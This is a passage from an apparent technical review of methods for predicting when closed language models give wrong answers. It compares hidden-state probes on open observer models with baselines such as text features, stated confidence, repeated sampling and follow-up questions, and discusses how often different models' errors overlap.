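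The good result on question answering is weaker evidence than it looks, because synthetic errors can be much easier to find. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic because its makers deliberately generated the false answers, whereas RAGTruth's errors arose while models did ordinary tasks. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, trained detectors on both collections using seven observers of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Every detector scored at least 0.997 on new HaluEval answers, but the best version for each observer scored between 0.814 and 0.837 on new RAGTruth ones.

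Singh and colleagues' detector combines eighteen kinds of measurement, including the observer's attention to the source documents at each layer and the score of a separate text classifier. It is more elaborate than the Grounding Probe's logistic regression but did not obviously perform better, although the two groups tested on different parts of RAGTruth, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

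Some groups had already read answers through a second model in 2025, though Rathmayr and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that probes a model other than the one that wrote the answer. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) uses the internal signals of six open models to score RAGTruth answers, including those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The method needs no training labels. It measures how much the open model's word probabilities change when random documents replace the real ones, and how late in the network its predictions settle. An answer looks suspicious if the documents make little difference and the predictions settle late.

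Yeh and colleagues found that two of their observers, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, gave stable results whichever model had written the answers. When Llama2-13B scored its own answers, the AUROC was 0.857. The Grounding Probe reached 0.916 on Llama2-13B's answers using a different model's hidden states. Thousands of labelled answers seem to have helped more here than access to the target's internals.

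### Checking facts without documents

Many questions come with no documents, so the observer has to rely on what it learned in training. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, studied long answers full of names, dates and citations. Their probes score every token, and the risk score for a name or date is the highest score among its tokens. A user can see which part of an answer is doubtful, whereas the Grounding Probe gives one score for the whole answer.

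The group had Claude 4 Sonnet, a closed model with web search, find each name, date or citation and look for evidence of it. They counted an item as false if Claude found it unsupported or could not find enough information. A human annotator checked 50 items and agreed with the labels on 84% of them. In a separate test, Claude caught 80.6% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

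Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five open models, from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-3.3-70B, using that model's own answers. They then fed each model the other four models' answers and applied its probe. The probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own.

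This is a harder test than leaving one target out of RAGTruth, because each probe had seen labelled answers from only one model. But the targets were all open models, and Claude labelled every answer. If Claude makes the same kinds of mistake on all five models' answers, a probe that has learned those mistakes will appear to transfer well. The observers also weren't frozen in this test. The researchers used LoRA, which adds small trainable components to a model's layers, and trained those components together with the probe. On Llama-3.1-8B's own answers, LoRA raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.894, so a plain linear probe might do worse on other models' answers too.

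Jang and colleagues found similar transfer with frozen observers and a very simple linear probe. They fitted the probe to an observer's judgements of its own answers, then applied it to another model's answers to the same trivia and exam questions. Its AUROC was within 0.009 of the AUROC for a probe fitted directly to the other model's answers. In the seven pairings with enough errors to be informative, the transferred probe's AUROC ranged from 0.763 to 0.903. All the models were open and had 7 to 14 billion parameters.

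All these experiments keep the probe on one observer and change only the text. *CHORD* (2026) reports a pilot study that instead moved trained detectors between three 8-billion-parameter models. The models' hidden states have the same length, so a probe trained on one can be applied directly to the others. Three kinds of detector worked well on the model that supplied their training data but fell to near chance on the other two. Rathmayr and colleagues had expected this but not tested it. An auditor who changes observers must therefore train a new probe.

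### What the observer has to know

The observer model's size seems to matter more when the facts must come from the model itself rather than from supplied documents. With documents, going from 3 to 14 billion parameters raised the Grounding Probe's AUROC by only 0.015, and Singh and colleagues' results varied by 0.023 across an eighteenfold range of sizes. Obeso and colleagues, who did not supply documents, found that probes on larger models did consistently better on every model's answers, although those probes also had more trainable components.

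In the same experiment, every probe did worse on the answers of larger models than on those of smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model may state true facts that the observer never learned, which makes them hard to distinguish from inventions. This matters for closed targets because a strong closed model will often know more than the open model reading its answers. If the closed model correctly names an obscure court case, a small observer may represent the name much as it would a fabricated one. Giving the observer the relevant documents avoids much of this problem, but the probe then tests only whether the documents support the answer.

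The probes also made many errors on the models' own answers. At a threshold that flagged 10% of true items as false, the best probes caught about 70% of the false items in long answers.

### Errors a model repeats every time

A common way to check a closed model is to ask the same question several times and distrust answers that vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such an answer a self-consistent error. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and fifteen more answers, drawn with some randomness, all mean the same thing as it.

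On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The scores of self-probes dropped less, from a range of 0.86 to 0.96 to a range of 0.75 to 0.86. When a model is consistently wrong, its hidden states look more like those of a correct answer.

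Another model often doesn't share the mistake. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error just as consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer, trained a probe on its hidden states, and combined the two scores:

score = (1 − λ)·s_target + λ·s_observer

Here s_target is the self-probe's score, s_observer is the observer probe's score, and λ, chosen on validation data, sets the observer's weight. Both probes are small neural networks instead of logistic regressions. Across four targets and two datasets, the combination raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.082 over the self-probe alone. With probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the gains were larger, from 0.050 to 0.100.

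A closed target has no s_target, so λ must be 1. Tan and colleagues report results at λ = 1 for one target, Qwen2.5-7B, on the science questions. That model's self-probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors.

| Observer | Observer probe alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |

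Each of the two large observers alone did better than the self-probe, which uses the target's own hidden states, and adding the self-probe raised their scores by at most 0.005. Even the 3-billion-parameter observers came within about 0.01 of the self-probe. For errors of this kind, an outsider who can't see the target's hidden states may therefore lose very little. But the large observers had about ten times as many parameters as the target, whereas an auditor of a leading closed model will usually have to use an observer smaller than the target.

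The 9.6% figure also comes from a single pair of models, and strong models increasingly make the same errors. This overlap helps a question-only probe, which can predict only the errors that the target shares with other models. A probe that reads the answer can also detect an error unique to the target, provided the observer has learned the right fact. But the overlap can hinder this second probe, because if both models learned the same falsehood, the observer's hidden states may look much as they do when it reads a true answer.

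## Why do different models' errors overlap, and what stays private to each?

A probe on an open model can predict many of a closed model's errors because some questions are hard for nearly every model, and because the probe's training labels show how well that closed model answers them. The closed model's other errors come from chance, from gaps in knowledge specific to that model, or from hidden parts of the service. When the open model is given only the question, the probe has little or no way to predict these errors.

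### The limit in principle

The observer computes its hidden states from the text by a fixed procedure. If one auditor wants to predict the errors of GPT-6 Astra and another those of Claude Opus 5.5, and both give the observer the same question, they get the same numbers. A theorem called the data-processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies to probes, turns this into a limit:

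I(Y; h(x)) ≤ I(Y; x)

Here Y is whether the target is wrong, x is the question, and h(x) is the observer's hidden state. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing the question can lose information about Y but can't add any.

Hidden states can't contain more information than the question they are computed from. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that a language model's representations are still much more useful in practice than the original sentence, even though both hold exactly the same information about a task. For example, the name of a minor medieval bishop is enough, in principle, to show that a question is obscure, but a logistic regression can't infer that from the letters. An observer model trained on a vast amount of text may represent obscure names differently from famous ones,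 and a linear probe can use that difference.

The probe can therefore learn what is specific to the target only from the labels. Suppose a provider secretly instructs its model to keep every answer short, and this causes errors on long calculations. If the instruction was in force when the auditor collected the labels, the probe can learn that long calculations are risky, even though nobody outside the company knows why. If the provider adds the instruction later, or only for some customers, the probe's scores stay the same even though the target's errors have changed.

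Because of the same limit, a probe that sees only the question cannot predict whether the target's random choice of words will lead to an error. An observer that also reads the answer r has a limit of I(Y; x, r), which is usually higher because r often contains traces of an unlucky word choice or a hidden instruction.

### A ceiling on question-only prediction

Luck alone can keep the AUROC far below 1. Suppose a target has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 500. On average, one run produces these results:

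| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 500 easier questions | 50 | 450 |
| 500 harder questions | 250 | 250 |

The best possible question-only predictor uses these exact chances to give every harder question the same high score and every easier one the same low score. The 300 wrong and 700 right answers form 210,000 pairs. In 112,500 of them (250 × 450), the wrong answer has the higher score. Another 85,000 are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000, or about 0.74.

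A self-probe that reads the target's hidden states before the answer has the same AUROC ceiling, because the answer hasn't been sampled yet. The ceiling depends on how much the target's chance of error varies between questions. If the chance were 99% on half the questions and 1% on the other half, the ceiling would be 0.99. If it were the same on every question, the ceiling would be 0.5. A low AUROC can mean that the observer is poor or that the target's errors are mostly luck, and an auditor can tell which only by asking the target the same questions several times.

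A better method might be able to predict the random part of a model's errors if that part had a pattern. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether answers to different questions tend to be right or wrong together. When one model's answers were drawn independently, Ali detected no such tendency. It appeared only when all the questions in one pass over the benchmark shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

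When a target always picks the most probable next token, the question alone determines whether it succeeds, because nothing is sampled at random. But when two answers are almost equally probable, the outcome still depends on small details of the target's computation that another model doesn't reproduce. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, self-probes for Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B did better when the model always picked the most probable token (0.84) than when it took a majority vote over five randomly sampled answers (0.76). The 7B version showed almost no difference, and for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B, the majority vote was much easier to predict (0.85 against 0.68).

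Mistakes in grading lower the measured AUROC further. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) derives a formula for a grader that flips each label at random with probability p:

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and a tenth of the labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.74 becomes 0.69.

### How often models fail together

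Studies of overlapping errors measure two things, which *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes. *Joint failure* is the share of questions that both models get wrong, out of those that at least one gets wrong. *Error agreement* is the share of jointly failed questions on which both models give the same wrong answer. A question-only probe relies on joint failure, because its labels record only whether the target was wrong. Error agreement matters more for an answer-reading probe, because its observer may treat the target's wrong answer as correct if it would give the same one.

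On exam questions, the correlation between two models' errors is usually around 0.4 or 0.5. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs drawn from four models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports average correlations among fifteen frontier models of 0.464 on a mixture of mostly easy benchmarks and 0.382 on hard questions from MMLU-Pro.

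If two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and 11 of those questions are the same, their errors have a correlation of 0.44. If the errors were unrelated, the models would share only four. Flagging every question the first model got wrong would catch 11 of the second model's 20 errors and raise 9 false alarms among its 80 correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. For two equally accurate models, this AUROC is always (1 + correlation) / 2. An observer probe can do better because it learns from thousands of the target's own results and gives each question a graded risk, while a single model's result on a question depends partly on that model's luck.

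The models' errors overlap most on the hardest questions. All fifteen frontier models were wrong on 3.3% of the mixed questions and 3.0% of the hard ones. A standard statistical model that ties all the errors to one common factor, fitted to the average correlation, predicts only 0.11% and 0.50%. The gap remained with only one model from each provider. The counts are small (16 and 6 questions), and a faulty answer key would produce the same pattern. Still, errors on questions like these are the easiest for an outsider to anticipate.

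High accuracy complicates the comparison, since two models that are right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Researchers correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. In the example of 100 questions, c_obs is 0.82 and c_exp is 0.68, so k is 0.44, the same as the correlation. The two measures are always equal when the models are equally accurate.

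In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined the error consistency metric to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both of their benchmarks, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

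Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend toward more similar errors in stronger models, even if those models miss only the hardest questions. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and they leave its cause open. It helps question-only prediction, although these comparisons paired models of similar strength and an auditor's observer is often weaker than the target.

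Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured error agreement on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice is a weak baseline because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike. Even so, in their regression on the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for company and architecture. On HELM, one model from Google and one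 from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time that both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An observer related to the target may therefore share more of its particular mistakes, but an outsider can't always tell which models are related.

Forecasting gives a much higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models' errors correlated at 0.822, 0.748 and 0.742 for the three pairs, an average of 0.771. All three are closed models from different companies, and Spiro concludes that they act as a single oracle with noise.

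That conclusion is too strong because the study calculates error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast, so every model's error contains the same outcome. If two forecasters know nothing and guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the questions resolve to yes, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. This overlap wouldn't help an observer predict the errors, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong even though nothing in the question hinted at it. A better sign of shared error in the same study is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

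### Where the shared part comes from

If many models represent difficulty in a form that a linear probe can read, almost any of them could serve as an observer. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict published difficulty scores. The best probes reached a rank correlation (where 1 is a perfect ordering) of 0.88 on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and 0.81 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. The difficulty scores for both sets of problems came from human contestants' results.

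Probes worked only slightly better on larger models. On the AMC problems, the fitted trend implies that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the gap to a perfect correlation by about 10%. This fits the earlier finding that an observer's size is a poor guide to how well it predicts errors.

On GSM8K, where the difficulty scores came from language models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell infer that models represent what people find hard better than what other models find hard. But their human and model scores also come from different problems, and school-level word problems may vary less in difficulty than competition problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* uses the same AMC problems for both kinds of score. Its probes predicted human difficulty at 0.83 to 0.87 and the model's own success rate at 0.40 to 0.64.

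Part of that gap is measurement noise. The human scores come from many students, while the success rates of gpt-oss-20b, which had the lowest correlations, came from five attempts per problem. But the small Qwen mathematics models had fifty attempts per problem and still reached a correlation of only 0.64. Noise therefore can't explain the whole gap, and a model's failures must depend on more than the difficulty people would recognise.

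Much of the signal in factual questions comes from the names they contain. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) reduced each question to its names and nouns, put them into the sentence "This text discusses A, B and C", and trained self-probes on the hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on the trivia set TriviaQA, and 74% and 54% on two other factual sets. They also kept 76% on MATH, probably because a word like "eigenvalue" signals an advanced topic. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the AUROC fell to about 0.49, since nouns like "savings account" don't indicate how complicated the calculation is.

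These results suggest that much of the overlap comes from questions that are hard for models in general. A person or place that appears rarely on the web appears rarely in every developer's training data, so many models lack the same facts. A long calculation gives any model more chances to make a mistake. Models may also inherit errors from the people who wrote their training text. Spiro found that before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters and models tended to be too optimistic on the same topics (a correlation of 0.87), but that figure rests on only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in the later data.

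Beyond general difficulty, there may be little pattern for an observer to learn. Ali looked across 24 models for groups of questions that depend on the same missing knowledge. After allowing for overall skill, the largest remaining pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, which came mostly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali traced part of the marginal pattern that was left to two pairs of near-identical models. Milios and Pal made a similar assumption when they adapted their router to a new model by adjusting only for its overall strength. But a test on 24 models could easily miss a small group of questions that only one or two of them get wrong.

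### Self-probes against observer probes

Ashuach and colleagues measured what stays private to each model directly by training self-probes and observer probes on the same labels. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in turn as the target, with the other two and a text-embedding model as observers. The probes read the last token of the question. The targets always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect their answers.

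On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. In mathematics, probes on other models matched them. On factual questions, only Gemma's self-probe was ahead, and probes on Gemma also usually predicted the other targets' errors best. This is probably because Gemma represents questions in a more useful form, which also seemed to be true of Qwen3.5-122B in the routing experiments.

The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement was hiding private signals. A probe can predict the target's failure from signs in the observer's states that the observer itself is about to fail, and this works whenever the two models agree. They therefore tested the trained probes, unchanged, only on questions that just one of the two models got right.

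The table gives the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best probe on another language model, averaged over layers. It includes an additional, larger model, Qwen3-32B, as both target and observer.

| Target | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
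| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

On factual disagreements, the self-probe did better for every target, and all four differences in the middle column are statistically significant. Results on HotpotQA were similar. On Mintaka, the third factual set, the advantage was less consistent, and it disappeared for Qwen3-32B. The self-probe had no advantage in mathematics. On GSM1K, observer probes beat the self-probes of the three smaller models, but each pair of those models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions.

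The advantage on facts was near zero in the early layers and became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network. Ashuach and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memory retrieval. Whether a model can recall a particular fact depends on its own training, and its hidden states begin to show this once it has tried to retrieve the fact. Any capable model can represent the difficulty of a calculation, because that difficulty is visible in the problem itself.

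A model's private errors are hard to predict even from its own hidden states. On TriviaQA questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, self-probes reached AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance) at their best layers. Shared difficulty can't help on these questions, because only one of the models failed. The AUROCs here are derived from Ashuach and colleagues' results, which also give each difference as a share of the room left for improvement.

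The gap probably also overstates what an outsider loses. On these questions, an observer probe that has picked up signs of the observer's own success or failure will be misled every time, because the target always did the opposite. Some of the self-probe's lead may come from this effect rather than from information in the target's states. An auditor also can't pick out these questions in advance, and over all questions, the loss from using another model's states was at most about 0.02 in the layer averages.

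### Predictors that read more than a linear probe

*Generalized Correctness Models* fine-tuned its predictors, so they could use information that a linear probe can't extract, but their results on MMLU point to a similar conclusion. The table shows the AUROCs for two models of about the same size.

| Target | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
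| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Given only the question, Qwen had a small advantage in predicting its own errors and Llama had none. Given Llama's answer as well, Qwen predicted Llama's errors far better than Llama did. Qwen scores higher on MMLU (83.5% against 78.3%), so it more often has the right answer to compare with Llama's. In a separate test of five models, which involved no training, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model but judged itself least well.

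Labels from other targets also helped. A single Qwen3-8B predictor trained on the results of eight models had an AUROC 0.041 higher on average than predictors trained on each target separately. On Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, it scored 0.876, while a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers scored 0.853. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847 when the researchers withheld the target's name. If each model's errors followed very different patterns, the AUROC should have fallen further.

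Predictions were more accurate with the full wording of an answer than with the chosen option alone. A target's uncertainty or muddled reasoning can show in its wording, so the answer can reveal some information that was previously private to the target. This applies less to the self-consistent errors discussed earlier, where the target gives the same wrong answer every time.

All of this is compatible with the small private signal that Ashuach and colleagues found. *Generalized Correctness Models* tested predictors on all questions together and didn't examine disagreements separately. Ashuach and colleagues also saw no general advantage for self-prediction across all questions.

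### What "model-specific" difficulty means

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* concludes that models encode a "model-specific" notion of difficulty in mathematics, where Ashuach and colleagues found nothing private. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the paper uses "model-specific" to mean different from human difficulty, and none of its experiments uses one model's states to predict another's success. For example, a problem that is tedious for students may be easy for every language model, so its difficulty for models would differ from its difficulty for people but still be common to all the models.

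The same study found that a model's settings change what it gets wrong. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort and trained a separate self-probe for each, using the majority answer from five attempts.

| Reasoning effort | Share of problems solved | AUROC of linear self-probe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 |

At high effort, a small neural network trained on the same hidden states recovered much of the lost performance, reaching 0.76, but at medium effort it did slightly worse than the linear probe. On the AMC problems, where the task was to predict success rates, it did worse than the linear probe at every effort level. The correlation for a predictor that used only the words of the problem also fell there, from 0.42 at low effort to 0.25 at high effort. So the problem text seems less useful for predicting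 which failures remain after the model has reasoned at length. With that much reasoning, the outcome depends on thousands of tokens that the model hasn't written when the probe reads its state.

As effort rose, the correlation between the difficulty the probes predicted for the model and human difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 to 0.45. Goel and colleagues found that stronger models' mistakes become more alike. Both findings can hold if models are diverging from people in the same way. In that case, a strong, recent observer should predict a strong target's errors better than human difficulty ratings do. None of these studies tested this on a closed model reasoning at high effort. Such a model is also harder for an outsider to predict, because the customer or the service may choose the effort separately for each request, and the observer's hidden state is the same whichever level the target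 used.

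## Do the hidden states add anything to cheaper signals?

A probe can predict errors well using only information that is available without a language model. If the target makes more mistakes in programming than in trivia, a probe can score well just by recognising code. It can also score well by detecting length if the target's long answers contain more mistakes than its short ones. A few lines of ordinary software can supply either signal, so a high AUROC doesn't by itself justify running a second model. The important measure is how much adding hidden states to such simple signals improves the predictions.

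| Cheaper signal | What it takes for each question | Available before the target answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Words or text embedding of the question | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Task type | A label such as "coding" | Yes |
| An open model's confidence in its own answer | One run of the open model | Yes |
| The target's stated confidence | A longer prompt to the target | No |
| Agreement between repeated answers | Several calls to the target | No |
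| An open model's probabilities for the target's answer | One or two passes of the open model | No |
| Follow-up questions to the target | Dozens of short calls, ideally with token probabilities | No |

### Text features and task type

In the routing experiments, a network given only a text embedding trailed the best observer by 0.03 to 0.07 and did as well as a weak observer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, though for self-probes, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They had Qwen3 4B and 8B write long solutions to hard mathematics problems, and decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05 AUROC.

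Their text baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared and how long the sentences were. A classifier built from many small decision trees used these features to reach an AUROC of 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The self-probe reached 0.81 on both, a statistically significant advantage but a smaller one than the group had required. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the predictions, so the two signals don't overlap completely.

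A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the decision trees. A study that gives the text baseline a weak classifier can therefore make hidden states look more valuable than they are. Outsiders may not be able to use this baseline, because a closed service may not return the target's full reasoning.

Task type alone can be a strong predictor of errors. In the earlier example of 500 easier and 500 harder questions, knowing only which group a question belonged to gave an AUROC of 0.74. If the easier questions were all trivia and the harder ones all programming, knowing the task type would give the same AUROC.

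Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, measured how much of the benefit of choosing between models comes from task type. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, answered 294 questions of seven types in Korean, English and Hindi. Lee ran everything twice and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 questions right, and at least one other model was right on another 29. Assigning one model to each task type recovered 21 of those 29, and taking language into account recovered two more, which left six for a router that examines each question individually.

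These figures probably overstate what task type can do. Lee used the same 42 questions to pick the best of fourteen models for each type and to score that choice, so some of the 21 will be due to luck. Each type also came from a single source, which makes task type hard to separate from a dataset's format. Lee didn't test hidden states, so an observer might have helped with the remaining six. But the three benchmarks in Varshney and colleagues' router experiments were also largely three different tasks, so a fixed choice of model for each benchmark would have been a useful baseline.

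### Stated confidence and an open model's probabilities

The simplest way to get a signal from the target is to ask it for a confidence score along with its answer. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) compared this score with one from another model, called a surrogate. GPT-4 and the surrogate, an open model called Llama 2 70B, answered the same multiple-choice questions from twelve datasets. The surrogate score was the probability Llama gave to its own answer, even when GPT-4 had chosen a different one.

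Their main measure, which they call AUC, is not AUROC. To compute it, rank the answers by confidence, keep the most confident fraction c, and find the accuracy A(c) of the answers kept. The AUC is the average of A(c) over all values of c:

AUC = ∫₀¹ A(c) dc

Random scores give an AUC equal to the target's overall accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. An AUC of 80.5% is therefore only 7 points better than chance. The table gives both measures for GPT-4, averaged over the twelve datasets.

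| Signal | AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2's probability | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| Both combined | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| GPT-4's stated confidence, sampled repeatedly | 82.8% | 0.719 |
| Repeated sampling combined with Llama 2's probability | 84.6% | 0.741 |

The combination is a weighted average:

score = (1 − α)·c_GPT-4 + α·c_Llama

The best α for GPT-4 was 0.4, but an α of 0.001 worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 83.0%. GPT-4 used only eight different confidence values across all the datasets and gave 0.9 for half of the questions. Even a tiny contribution from Llama put those tied answers in a useful order.

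The best AUC, 84.6%, also required asking GPT-4 each question five times. Repeated sampling without Llama reached 82.8%, so Llama added 1.8 points of AUC, or 0.022 of AUROC. For GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was close to chance, Llama's probability was much more useful and raised the AUROC from 0.514 to 0.708. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the transfer to questions that are hard for both models. GPT-4's correct answers correlated at 0.39 with those of Llama 2 70B and at 0.19 with those of the weaker 13B version.

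None of this used hidden states, and the surrogate score on its own needed no graded answers. A question-only observer probe does need graded answers, and it should beat the open model's own confidence before anyone concludes that the hidden states add something.

### Probabilities for the target's own output

An open model can also judge what the target has written. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, applied this to agents, which are models that act by calling software tools or writing code. The open model, usually Qwen3-32B, reads the conversation, the tool descriptions and the proposed action. One score, the verdict, is the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct. Another is the probability it gives to the values in the call, such as a date or an amount. A third corrects this for values that would be likely whatever the user had asked:

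request-PMI = log P(value | full context) − log P(value | context without the request)

For example, a call to book a table for two people contains the number "2", which is very common. If "2" is just as probable without the request, the score is near 0, and the request gives no support for that value.

Scores based on the open model's probabilities for the call predicted errors better than repeated sampling did when the target rarely varied its output. Two closed models from one family produced the same call in 94% to 96% of repeated samples, so agreement between samples predicted their errors poorly, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.62. The open model's scores reached 0.72 to 0.77. On two open-weight targets with more varied output, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81 and the open model's scores had no clear advantage.

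The advantage over stated confidence also varied. Across five datasets combined, the verdict's AUROC was only 0.022 higher than the agent's stated confidence achieved. But on 139 programming solutions from a closed target, a larger open model's verdict scored 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the target's stated confidence.

Zhao and colleagues also compared two measures of Qwen3-32B's confidence in its judgement, a written score from 0 to 100 and the probability of its verdict. The probability had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six datasets. When a hidden-state probe beats the observer's written judgement, much of its advantage may therefore come from having a finer scale, so it is fairer to compare the probe with the observer's output probabilities.

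In some tasks, a higher probability indicates a higher risk of error, because a common default value may get a higher probability than the unusual one the user wanted. Zhao and colleagues use graded examples to find out whether a higher probability indicates more or less risk, so even a method without a trained probe can need some grading.

### Follow-up questions to the target

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, get more out of the target by questioning it after it has answered. They use about fifty yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", most of them written by GPT-4. Each reply becomes one number:

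z_j = P(yes | question, answer, follow-up j)

A linear classifier trained on graded answers predicts whether an answer is correct, using the fifty or so numbers and a few direct confidence scores instead of a hidden state. No single follow-up has to be a good test, because the classifier learns which replies tend to accompany errors. Replies still carried some information when unrelated sentences replaced the questions.

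The method needs no hidden states, but it works best with the target's token probabilities, which many closed services no longer return. An outsider can estimate each probability by asking the same follow-up question several times and counting the yeses. In a test on GPT-3.5, using these estimates lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. This could be expensive, since asking fifty questions ten times each would take 500 short calls for every answer checked.

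The comparison with hidden states used self-probes on three sizes of Llama 3. The table shows the range of AUROCs over those sizes.

| Dataset | Self-probe | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 0.65–0.71 | 0.95–0.96 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.70–0.71 | 0.89–0.96 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.70–0.87 | 0.70–0.90 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.84–0.95 | 0.72–0.96 |
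| HaluEval (false answers) | 0.60–0.67 | 0.60–0.75 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.54–0.59 | 0.53–0.54 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.96–1.00 | 0.79–0.86 |

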